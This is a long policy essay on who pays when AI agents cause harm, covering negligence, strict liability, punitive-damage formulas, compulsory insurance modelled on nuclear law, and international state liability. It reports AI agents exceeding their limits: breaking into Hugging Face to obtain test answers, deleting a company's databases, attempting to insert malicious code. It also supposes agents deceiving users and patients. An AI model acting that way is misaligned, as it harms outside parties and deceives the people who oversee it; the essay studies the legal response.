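In the United States, the victim of a runaway agent would probably start with a negligence claim. Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* that Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told a congressional panel that lawyers would pursue the company rather than its model.

Weil thought Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably by relaxing its models' safeguards for the test. But OpenAI could reply that testing a less restricted model was useful and that the decision was reasonable given what it knew. OpenAI's later report of missed warning signs would help Hugging Face answer this defence.

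A claimant would have an easier case if a human employee had done the same thing, because an employer generally pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable. Weil explains that courts cannot apply this rule to AI agents, because the agents are neither employees nor legal persons with duties of their own.

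Changing the law to cover agents would only partly solve the problem. Weil compares agents to a nightclub's bouncer. The club pays if he is too rough while working at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were like the rough bouncer, since they used unlawful means to do the test OpenAI had given them. Many safety researchers worry most about accidents in which an agent pursues a goal that it picked up accidentally in training. That agent would be more like the bouncer who left his post, so its developer would probably escape liability.

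Product liability might not help much either. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, and even if one did, a claim about the system's design could raise much the same questions as a negligence claim. The test for a design in an influential 1998 summary of American product liability law is largely whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Jones Walker, an American law firm, notes that California's 2025 law on AI defences does not create strict liability either.

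Courts could impose strict liability without a new statute by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they already treat blasting and crop dusting. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro argues that courts can use this existing doctrine to decide who should pay, because nobody can completely remove the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure.

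There are two versions of the test. Under the newer one, an activity must be uncommon and must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Under the older one, courts weigh six factors:

- how high the risk is
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
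- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

Frontier AI fits parts of both tests. Training the most capable models is uncommon because few companies can afford it, but using them is common, and a court would have to decide which activity to judge. There is also evidence that ordinary precautions do not remove the risk. OpenAI had trained its models not to attack outside systems and had isolated the test environment, but the attack still happened. Mondaq also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models took 19 unauthorised actions across 122 sessions. In one case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

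The missed warning signs would help a claimant prove negligence, but they would also let OpenAI argue that better care could have prevented the attack, in which case the activity might not be abnormally dangerous. Weil, writing before OpenAI published its full report, thought the company's precautions were not obviously careless and saw the attack as a good example of risk that remains despite them.

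The kind of harm is another obstacle. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which is very different from the injuries and damaged buildings in a blasting case. A court could consider what similar agents might do to a power grid, but it would have to rely more on expert forecasts than on past accidents. Weil would not apply strict liability to every AI system. Vox's *Can the courts save us from dangerous AI?* gives a chess program as an example of a system the rule would not cover.

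### What the cases and bills of 2026 have tested

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack are poor tests of these doctrines. If LASST proves that people at OpenAI knowingly caused the access, the court may never need to consider liability for a pure accident. Neither LASST's case nor Bonta's would require a court to calculate Hugging Face's losses from the attack and make OpenAI pay for them.

Delangue ruled out a claim by Hugging Face, which would have raised those questions directly. Weil observed that the company would have faced few practical obstacles, because the defendant had identified itself, could afford to pay and had publicly described its decision to weaken the safeguards. If a victim in such a strong position does not sue, the threat of damages may have little effect on developers. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still described essential gaps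 in liability, especially for the companies that build models.

Legislators could act before a suitable case reaches court. Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which would cover accidents where nobody can prove fault. Suppose someone tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities and hides this from its user. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, they would instead have to show that a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then pay, however careful it had been.

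Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, which is difficult to apply to an AI system. Rhode Island's bill would let a court draw the same conclusion about the system as it would about a human who behaved similarly, unless the defendant rebuts it. Legislators in New York have introduced a bill based on the same principle. An advantage of a statute is that developers would know the rule before the first accident, whereas judges can't set one until someone brings a case.

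The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way of enforcing AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The bill could expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026).

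The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can shift losses between the provider and its customers, but they would not normally bind a third party such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to them.

The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill would apply strict liability only to catastrophes. An accident would qualify if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill would also cover only powerful general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would exclude routine claims and small developers, but also accidents like the Hugging Face attack. It would therefore apply mainly where a developer might be unable to pay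 the damages.

### Harm that a developer cannot pay for

Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer has $50 billion, it can lose no more than that in a lawsuit, and its expected loss is only $5 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $5 million on removing the risk, even though the expected harm is 200 times as large.

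This is the judgment-proof problem. Strict liability does not solve it, because a court order to pay $10 trillion would affect this developer no more than an order to pay $50 billion. In the worst catastrophes, there might be no working court, or nobody left to sue.

Compulsory insurance would make more money available, although insurers would not cover the largest losses. A proposal published in Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay, which would also give them a reason to monitor each other's safety. But Weil has written that sharing liability among several parties would raise the largest payable loss less than tenfold. Even ten developers with $50 billion each could pay only 5% of $10 trillion in damages.

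Critics have cited such losses as a reason to doubt that tort law can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. In a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepted that existing law falls short on very large harms but argued that changes to tort law could help.

### Extra damages for smaller accidents

Weil mainly proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. If a smaller accident shows that a system also risked causing harm too large to compensate, a court would order extra damages for that risk. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some become ill. Their injuries are small enough to compensate, but they show that the developer released a system it did not really control.

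Let p be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, H the cost of the catastrophe, and q the chance that the model causes a smaller accident for which the developer has to pay. The expected cost of the catastrophe is pH. The developer pays the extra charge, X, only if the smaller accident happens, so its expected payment is qX. To make the developer's expected payment equal the expected cost of the catastrophe:

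qX = pH

X = pH/q

A 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected harm of $1 billion. If the smaller accident has a 1% chance of happening, the charge is $1 billion divided by 0.01, or $100 billion. The developer would pay this on top of compensation to the victims of the smaller accident.

Even a very large company might not be able to pay $100 billion. That is almost twice the $53 billion that Alibaba announced for its superintelligence roadmap, and a company that has promised to invest that much may not have it available for damages. The charge could still be useful if a developer can pay only part of it. A developer with $50 billion would have a 1% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $500 million. This is half the expected harm from the catastrophe, but 100 times what the developer would expect to lose if courts could charge it only after the catastrophe.

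Bankruptcy also distorts the incentive. Halving p would reduce the charge from $100 billion to $50 billion but save this developer nothing, because it could pay at most $50 billion in either case. Halving q would save it $250 million by making the smaller accident less likely. The developer would therefore gain most from preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits, even if this did nothing to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

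Weil's full formula also covers models that could cause several kinds of smaller accident. The extra damages for one claimant, S, are:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected cost of harm too large to compensate, written pH above. CP is the claimant's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected when it made its decision. Suppose the only possible smaller accident costs $10 million and has a 1% chance of happening. CP is $10 million and CT is $100,000, so CP/CT is 100. Multiplying N by 100 gives the same $100 billion as before.

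CT should be the harm expected beforehand. Weil suggests that juries could estimate it from the harm the system actually did, but that estimate could be badly wrong after an unlikely accident. In this example, CP and CT would both be $10 million, so the charge would be only $1 billion. With a 1% chance of paying it, the developer would expect to pay $10 million for a risk worth $1 billion.

The last part of the formula adjusts for how closely each kind of accident is connected to the catastrophe. EP measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when the developer takes precautions against the claimant's kind of accident. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0 if they leave that risk unchanged. EA is the average EP across all compensable harms. Suppose half the expected compensation is for break-ins by runaway agents, with an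 EP of 1, and half is for bookkeeping errors, with an EP of 0. EA is then 0.5, so the formula doubles the extra damages for a break-in and removes them for a bookkeeping error.

This adjustment is meant to stop developers from preventing only the smaller accidents. If a precaution halves the number of break-ins but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the charge for each break-in doubles, so the developer's expected payment stays the same. As Weil acknowledges, the developer could still escape the charge by eliminating all compensable accidents. It would also benefit if it could not afford the larger charge.

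### Trout's objections

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to Weil's proposal. The legal objection is that American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for making a defendant pay them for a catastrophe that did not happen. Trout warns that the proposal would require a major change across tort law and might violate the constitutional right to due process.

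In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that the change would be difficult for courts. He says judges have the power to make it but could not limit it to AI, so legislation is more likely to succeed. A statute could remove the need to prove malice or recklessness, but the constitutional problem would remain. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages much above nine times the compensation would rarely satisfy due process. In the example, a $100 billion charge for a $10 million accident would be 10,000 times the compensation.

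Trout also doubts that courts could easily find smaller accidents connected to the risk of catastrophe. The events of 2026 weaken this objection. Scarcella and Merken (2026), in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had breached outside companies. According to The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*, OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". But these accidents do not show how likely a catastrophe is, so they only partly answer the objection. Weil thought the catastrophic risk in the Hugging Face case might have been small, because the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test, though he pointed out that nothing except their narrow goal had prevented worse harm.

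Weil concedes that his proposal would not work well if developers expected few warning shots before a catastrophe. If a system behaved well until it could cause a disaster, courts would have no smaller accident for which to award damages. In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) also accepts that damages would have little influence on governments, which are often immune from lawsuits and respond more to politics than to cost. Damages would therefore be a weak restraint if a state took over the leading AI laboratories.

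Trout also objects that courts would have to improvise their estimates. Weil would have experts examine specific ways a model might cause a catastrophe and estimate whether it could do so and how likely it would be to try. A jury would then choose a figure within the range of estimates a reasonable developer could have reached before the accident.

If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.001% and another at 0.1%, the charge in the example could be anywhere from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Weil's method would give the jury more evidence, but the jury would still have little basis for choosing between the two experts.

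Trout also expects the threat of such damages to be a confusing incentive, and thinks developers might gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety. The formula does give developers who could pay the charge a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe, since halving it would save them $500 million in expected damages. But lawyers who halved the chance of losing the case would save them just as much. Trout would prefer to collect the money in advance, by having developers pay a risk-based fee into a compulsory government programme before they train a model.

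## The case for compulsory insurance with government behind it

Ordinary insurance also collects money before an accident. A business pays a premium every year, and its insurer pays if something goes wrong. For an AI developer, smaller yearly premiums could replace a huge bill that may never come, and the company would pay them while still deciding how much to spend on safety.

In the ten-billion-dollar example, $30 million of extra testing would have removed a 1% chance of the accident. Suppose the law made the developer pay for the whole loss and insure itself against it. An insurer that agreed with the 1% estimate would charge $100 million plus its own costs and profit. If the developer did the testing, the insurer could drop that charge, and the developer would come out at least $70 million ahead. Without liability or insurance, the same testing would have saved it only $2 million.

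### How insurance could change what developers do

Insurance can only have this effect if someone can claim against the developer, because otherwise the developer has no liability to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy document, warned that insurance would probably not work without liability.

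The insurer also has to tell careful developers from careless ones. Car insurers can use millions of past claims to judge risk, but catastrophes are too rare for that, so insurers have to model how one might unfold, as they do for hurricanes and terrorist attacks. An insurer could then charge a developer more for a poorly isolated test environment, make better isolation a condition of cover, send inspectors, and refuse a claim if the developer had broken the conditions. It could also make the developer pay the first part of any loss (the deductible), so that an accident would still cost the developer money.

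If the law required insurance, an insurer could stop a release by refusing to cover it. A private company would then have a power that usually belongs to a regulator.

Voluntary insurance would probably miss the developers that need it most. A company has little reason to insure against damages so large that it would go bankrupt before paying them in full. The developer that gets ahead in a race to build AI may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, and it would see the premium as a waste of money.

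### Trout's scheme

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes compulsory insurance for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define these by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure or threat, or what was affected, such as critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly liable for these events. A developer could still argue that the victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it, but would lose most other defences.

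The developer would also be the only party that victims could sue. This rule, called channelling, would help insurers because they would not have to set money aside for claims against the developer's cloud provider and business customers as well as the developer over the same accident.

Liability would be capped, since unlimited liability would make premiums unaffordable. Trout wants the cap to be well above what a developer could pay by itself, but doubts that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful. They would probably just build less. Private insurers could not cover nearly that much. Trout later estimated that the most insurance any company could buy was about $20 billion.

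The government would therefore act as insurer of last resort and charge a fee, which Trout prefers to Weil's extra damages. The fee for each large training run would depend on how much computing power the run used, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and on how dangerous experts thought such a model would be. A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and experts would estimate their likelihood in a regular survey.

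The survey would include developers because they know the most about their own models, but they would have a reason to understate the danger. To encourage honesty, the government would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but the group expected only 15% to do so, everyone who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, an expert who believes that most others are honest, and who has nothing else at stake, can expect to earn the most by answering honestly. The government could also ignore a developer's own estimates when setting its fee, so that understating the danger would help only its rivals. It would fine developers heavily for colluding.

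Trout would use some of the fees to match what developers spend on safety research, with more generous matching for projects that several developers support. Under the formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while a project that received $4 million from one developer would get no matching money.

Trout acknowledges that these methods need more testing. A larger problem is that the survey rewards experts for answering honestly, but honest experts can be wrong, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check their answers against.

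### How American nuclear insurance works

Trout's model is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. Utilities had largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers did not want to cover a new technology that might cause enormous damage. The Act made insurance compulsory and limited what a plant's owner could owe the public after an accident. Money to pay victims now comes in layers:

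- **Private insurance.** The owners of each site buy $500 million of cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The American Nuclear Society notes that the requirement rose from $450 million in January 2024.
- **A charge on the whole industry.** If damages exceed $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. With 95 reactors taking part, this makes about $15 billion available. The owners pay only after an accident, in annual instalments.
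- **A surcharge.** If that is still not enough, each owner pays up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. This adds about $750 million.
- **Congress.** Beyond that, Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more help.

A total of just over $16 billion is available before Congress steps in. Victims of a large accident might have to wait for some of it. Once payments pass 15% of the available money, a federal court must approve a plan for whom to pay first, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

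Most of this money would come from the owners of other reactors, although Price-Anderson is often described as government insurance. The government once charged plants for the protection it provided itself. The fee was a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power output, so owners could not lower it by running their plants more safely. Trout's risk-based fee is meant to correct this.

### The same layers for a ten-billion-dollar accident

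Under the nuclear rules, private insurance would cover the first $500 million of a $10 billion accident, and the industry would pay the remaining $9.5 billion. That comes to $100 million for each of the 95 reactors, well below the limit. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. The table compares the nuclear industry with a group of five AI developers, first under the same limits and then under higher, hypothetical ones.

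| Who pays | 95 reactors, nuclear limits | 5 AI developers, nuclear limits | 5 AI developers, higher limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| All members together | $9.5 billion | $0.8 billion | $5 billion |
| Government or victims | $0 | $8.7 billion | $3 billion |

Under the nuclear limits, the AI scheme would pay only about 13% of the damage. Under the higher limits, each developer would buy $2 billion of private cover and owe up to $1 billion after an accident at any of the five companies. The government would pay the remaining $3 billion.

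The way the government charges for its $3 billion strongly affects how much a developer gains from testing. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the developer that creates the risk would pay about $20 million for private insurance, before the insurer's costs and profit. Its share of the industry charge has an expected cost of $10 million, and a risk-based government fee would add $30 million. Removing the risk would therefore save the developer $60 million, twice the cost of the testing. With a flat government fee, the testing would save only $30 million, and the developer would break even.

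The other four developers would face an expected cost of $40 million from a risk they did not create, so they would have a reason to press for the testing. The nuclear industry's experience suggests this pressure may come late. Congress added the industry charge in 1975, but plant owners set up an effective body to police each other only after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania four years later.

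### What insurers were selling in late 2026

AI developers could not buy $2 billion of this cover in 2026. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times in October, put the limit on Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models at $50 million, or 0.5% of a $10 billion accident. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in describing a gap, but Munich Re's limit supports his claim.

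Developers have ordinary business policies, but these may not cover an accident like the Hugging Face attack. According to Stewarts, a developer's cyber policy does not automatically cover attacks that the developer's agents launch on others. Its professional liability policy will generally require a claim that the developer did something wrong, so it would fit badly with strict liability, under which a developer can be liable without having done anything wrong.

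Businesses that use AI often don't know whether their insurance covers it. Aon, a large insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither expressly cover nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent risk. The ambiguity may help a business after an accident, since courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour. But an insurer that has not priced the risk gives the business no reason to use AI more safely.

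Some insurers are responding by excluding AI from their policies. In January, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one removes coverage for injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by the technology from general liability policies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

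Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions. Nick Studer, who heads its brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that the exclusions would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes. Marsh plans to advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them. It represents the businesses that buy insurance, so it has good reason to want broad cover. Exclusions could have one advantage, though, because once ordinary policies no longer cover AI unintentionally, insurers can sell separate cover at a price that reflects the risk.

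Some insurers already cover AI risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which a former Anthropic employee co-founded, and Testudo both work with the Lloyd's of London market. Insurers often test an AI system in simulations before they agree to cover it, which amounts to a basic audit. Many cyber insurers have also added explicit cover for AI, sometimes with low limits. For example, a business with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

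Even explicit cover can exclude accidents in which nobody breaks into a system. In April, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. The agent used valid credentials, so a policy that covers only unauthorised access might not have paid.

### Why correlated losses are hard to insure

Insurance normally works because most customers don't have accidents at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the accidents are unrelated, there will nearly always be between 70 and 130 claims, so $130 million a year is enough to pay them.

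Now suppose all 10,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, and their only risk is a serious flaw in it that has a 1% chance of appearing each year. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer will usually pay nothing and occasionally pay $10 billion. The insurer would need about 77 years to save that much at $130 million a year. Signing up more businesses that use the same model would make the problem worse.

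An executive at Aon made the same point to the Financial Times, according to Infosecurity Magazine, saying that insurers could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. Some insurers now exclude failures that affect many customers at once.

Insurers could charge more and hold money in reserve, but this is expensive. European rules require them to have enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A loss with a 1% annual chance is more likely than that, so an insurer with only this business would need almost the full $10 billion in reserve. If investors wanted an extra 6% a year for tying up their money, the reserve would cost $600 million a year, six times the expected loss. An insurer with many unrelated kinds of business would need less, but AI could still be among its largest risks.

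This helps explain why insurers quoted Trout high prices in 2025, roughly 6% to 10% of the limit for catastrophic AI cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. If the insurer had a 1% chance each year of having to pay the full amount, its expected loss would be only $3 million. Trout expected developers to struggle to find an insurer for cover above about $500 million.

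The nuclear industry avoids much of this cost by collecting most of the money after an accident, so nobody has to keep $15 billion in reserve. But the companies that owe the money may be short of it by then. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, nearly all of Japan's reactors shut down for several years. A serious AI accident could similarly drive customers away from every developer, or lead governments to halt developers' work, just as their payments came due. A government can borrow the money immediately and recover it over many years, which is a good reason for it to back the scheme.

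### Whether insurers make firms safer

If a government pays for the worst losses, it needs private insurers to reduce risk as well as collect premiums. Supporters point to insurers' long history of doing this. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance with encouraging safer buildings in Philadelphia. All three have worked for AIUC, which would benefit from a law requiring AI insurance.

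Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance makes firms safer when they would otherwise take too little care and the insurer has both a reason and the means to change what they do. When these conditions aren't met, insurance may make firms more careless. Trout works for AIUC, although the company did not pay for this research.

To see whether developers would otherwise take too little care, Trout asked which of them could pay $20 billion in damages, an amount that insurers might just be able to cover. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, while startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might manage if they raised more money from investors, and xAI had Elon Musk's wealth behind it. Several of these companies have grown quickly since, so more of them might be able to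 pay today.

Trout concluded that an inability to pay was not the industry's main problem, at least for accidents that insurers could cover. The race for customers, overconfidence, and the temptation to leave costly safety research to rivals probably mattered more. This was a change from Trout's earlier work. Trout doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if he had to keep $20 billion in the bank in case of an accident. If that is right, having more money available won't do much by itself, and insurers will have to influence how developers work. The example is also of little use for judging a $10 trillion catastrophe, which none of these companies could pay for.

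Nuclear power offers some of the best evidence that insurers can influence a dangerous industry. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings broadly match those of the government regulator. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer.

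But pricing a risk well does not prevent an accident. The pool already covered Three Mile Island when its reactor partly melted down in 1979. Afterwards, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants, and a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. An owner must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the institute's inspections affect the premium. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself. The insurer's share of the credit is hard to judge, because the accident had also frightened the owners and the government could still take away their licences.

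In other industries, insurance has had mixed effects. Studies that Trout cites suggest it reduces the risk of rare, serious pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, but sometimes increases frequent, minor pollution. Drivers who let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer, but they were already safer than average, and less careful drivers might not have responded the same way.

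*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance. According to Trout's account of their research, insurers have struggled to judge how secure a particular company is and rely heavily on cruder measures, such as its size and industry. Insurers have also hired lawyers who help companies keep damaging findings secret. This secrecy may reduce what a company owes but make the next attack more likely, because others can't learn from its mistakes. OpenAI published the warning signs it had missed before the Hugging Face attack, but an insurer facing a negligence claim might well have advised it not to.

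Cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, but American cyber insurers still paid out only about 32% of the premiums they collected. Insurers protected themselves with many exclusions and low limits, so the low payouts are little evidence of whether their customers became safer.

Trout replies that even crude premiums can help, because a developer that pays more when it releases models more widely has a reason to slow down, whether or not the insurer can judge its safety work. Insurers can also require precautions. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, a standard practice. Insurers can easily check whether a company uses it, but nobody has an equally simple way to check whether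 a developer can control its agents.

The liability rule also affects insurers' incentives. If courts in negligence cases require only the industry's usual precautions, a single insurer that covered every developer could keep claims down by discouraging any of them from raising that standard. Strict liability removes this incentive because developers are liable whatever precautions are usual.

### Moral hazard and public subsidy

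Insurance can make a developer less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem called moral hazard. A startup worth $1 billion has at most that much to lose in a $10 billion accident, so insurance takes away little of its reason to be careful. Alphabet could lose the full $10 billion, so it would have much less reason to spend on safety if an insurer covered the whole loss and could not tell how careful the company was. Compulsory insurance could therefore improve incentives for poorer developers and weaken them for richer ones.

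Weil would deal with this by having insurance pay only after a company had used up its own assets. The company would then have as much to lose as before, but an accident could still ruin it. A large deductible would be a compromise.

The details of the law would matter a lot. Trout warns against requiring about $100 million of general AI insurance with many exclusions. Under such a law, insurers would exclude the worst accidents, and the largest companies could buy the cover from their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge them. Trout would instead require only the leading developers to insure, for at least $2 billion each, against named catastrophes that the policy could not exclude. The insurer would have to be financially strong and could not belong to just one developer. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual insurer, since its owners would share the savings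 from safety research. If they refused, the government could make insurers form a pool.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld objects to strict liability partly because of its effect on insurance. Many injured people already have health insurance, so making companies insure against the same injuries means paying for cover twice, and customers bear the extra cost through higher prices. Geistfeld argues that this could leave people worse off even if strict liability prevented some accidents. The objection is strongest for everyday injuries and weaker against a scheme like Trout's, because ordinary policies commonly exclude or limit cover for catastrophes.

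Another objection is that public cover subsidises developers, who would keep the profits from dangerous models while taxpayers paid for the worst accidents. Trout answers that taxpayers already carry this risk. After a disaster, a government would almost certainly help the victims and might rescue companies it considered essential to the economy or national security. Developers pay nothing for that protection now, so charging them for it would reduce the subsidy.

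This is convincing as long as the government charges enough. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost the government $3 billion, but the survey puts the chance at 0.1%. The fee would be $3 million instead of $30 million, and the developer would receive a subsidy of $27 million. Developers would have an incentive to lobby for a low estimate. Trout regards national compensation funds as the worst form of insurance for moral hazard, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate. The American oil spill fund, for example, relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. A badly priced government fee would have a similar fault. Trout would give the programme an expiry date, so that legislators had to review it and could move more of the risk to private insurers.

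Trout's fee could still be useful for a catastrophe so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards. It would then be, in effect, a tax on dangerous development, since the government could not keep its promise to pay.

A government would also have to decide whether its scheme covered victims abroad, who suffer 80% of the loss in the ten-billion-dollar example. Covering them would make insurance five times as expensive for the country's own developers, so it might cover only losses at home. The developer would then have to insure an expected loss of $20 million instead of $100 million, and would again have no financial reason to spend $30 million on the testing that would have protected everyone.

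## The case for making states answer to one another

The home state could order that testing regardless of what its insurance scheme covered. But it bears none of the $80 million of expected loss in other countries, so it has no selfish reason to order it. International law gives those countries one way to change this, because a state that fails to take reasonable care over a dangerous activity can owe compensation to the states it harms.

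Even a modest chance of having to pay could matter. Suppose the home state believed it would have to compensate other countries in full after an accident with probability q. Its expected loss would rise from $20 million to $(20 + 80q) million, which exceeds the $30 million cost of the testing when q is above one in eight. If it expected to settle such claims for half their value, q would have to be above one in four.

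The home state is also usually the only one that can inspect a developer's laboratory, demand changes or halt a project. It collects taxes from the industry and may gain a military advantage. Kenya has none of these powers to protect the hospital in the earlier example. Refusing to buy the technology would not be enough to protect Kenya either, since agents broke into Hugging Face even though the company was not using them.

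### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent fumes across the border into the American state of Washington, where they damaged crops and trees. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932 and to leave the rest to a tribunal, which awarded another $78,000. In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal held that a state may not use its land, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada had to make sure that the smelter's owner stopped the pollution.

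The Trail Smelter case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had already agreed to pay for proven damage, so the tribunal did not have to decide how careful a government must be. In 1949 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states, set a broader rule that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Mines in Albanian waters had killed 44 British sailors, and the court held Albania liable because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

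The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, spent nearly three decades turning these cases into general rules for dangerous but lawful activities. Its members disagreed most about whether a state should pay for harm it had tried to prevent. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that his predecessor as leader of the project first proposed strict liability for states. Opponents replied that the activities were lawful. Developing countries were also thinking of the gas disaster at Bhopal, in India, where a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide owned the plant. They did not want to be liable for risks that a foreign company controlled and that they could not assess.

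The International Law Commission eventually split the problem in two, and covered prevention in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Under these articles, a state has to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to other states, or at least to minimise the risk. They cover activities that are likely to cause significant harm and those that have only a small chance of causing a disaster. The duty is one of due diligence, so a state that takes proper care has not broken it even if an accident happens.

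The second text, the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), deals with the victims of such an accident. It would make the operator, whoever controls the activity, primarily liable without proof of fault. Industry or state funds could add money if the operator's money ran out. The Commission left open how much the state itself should pay, and it deliberately made the principles non-binding. The 2001 articles have not become a treaty either. The Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015), an official record of the project, lists no treaty based on them.

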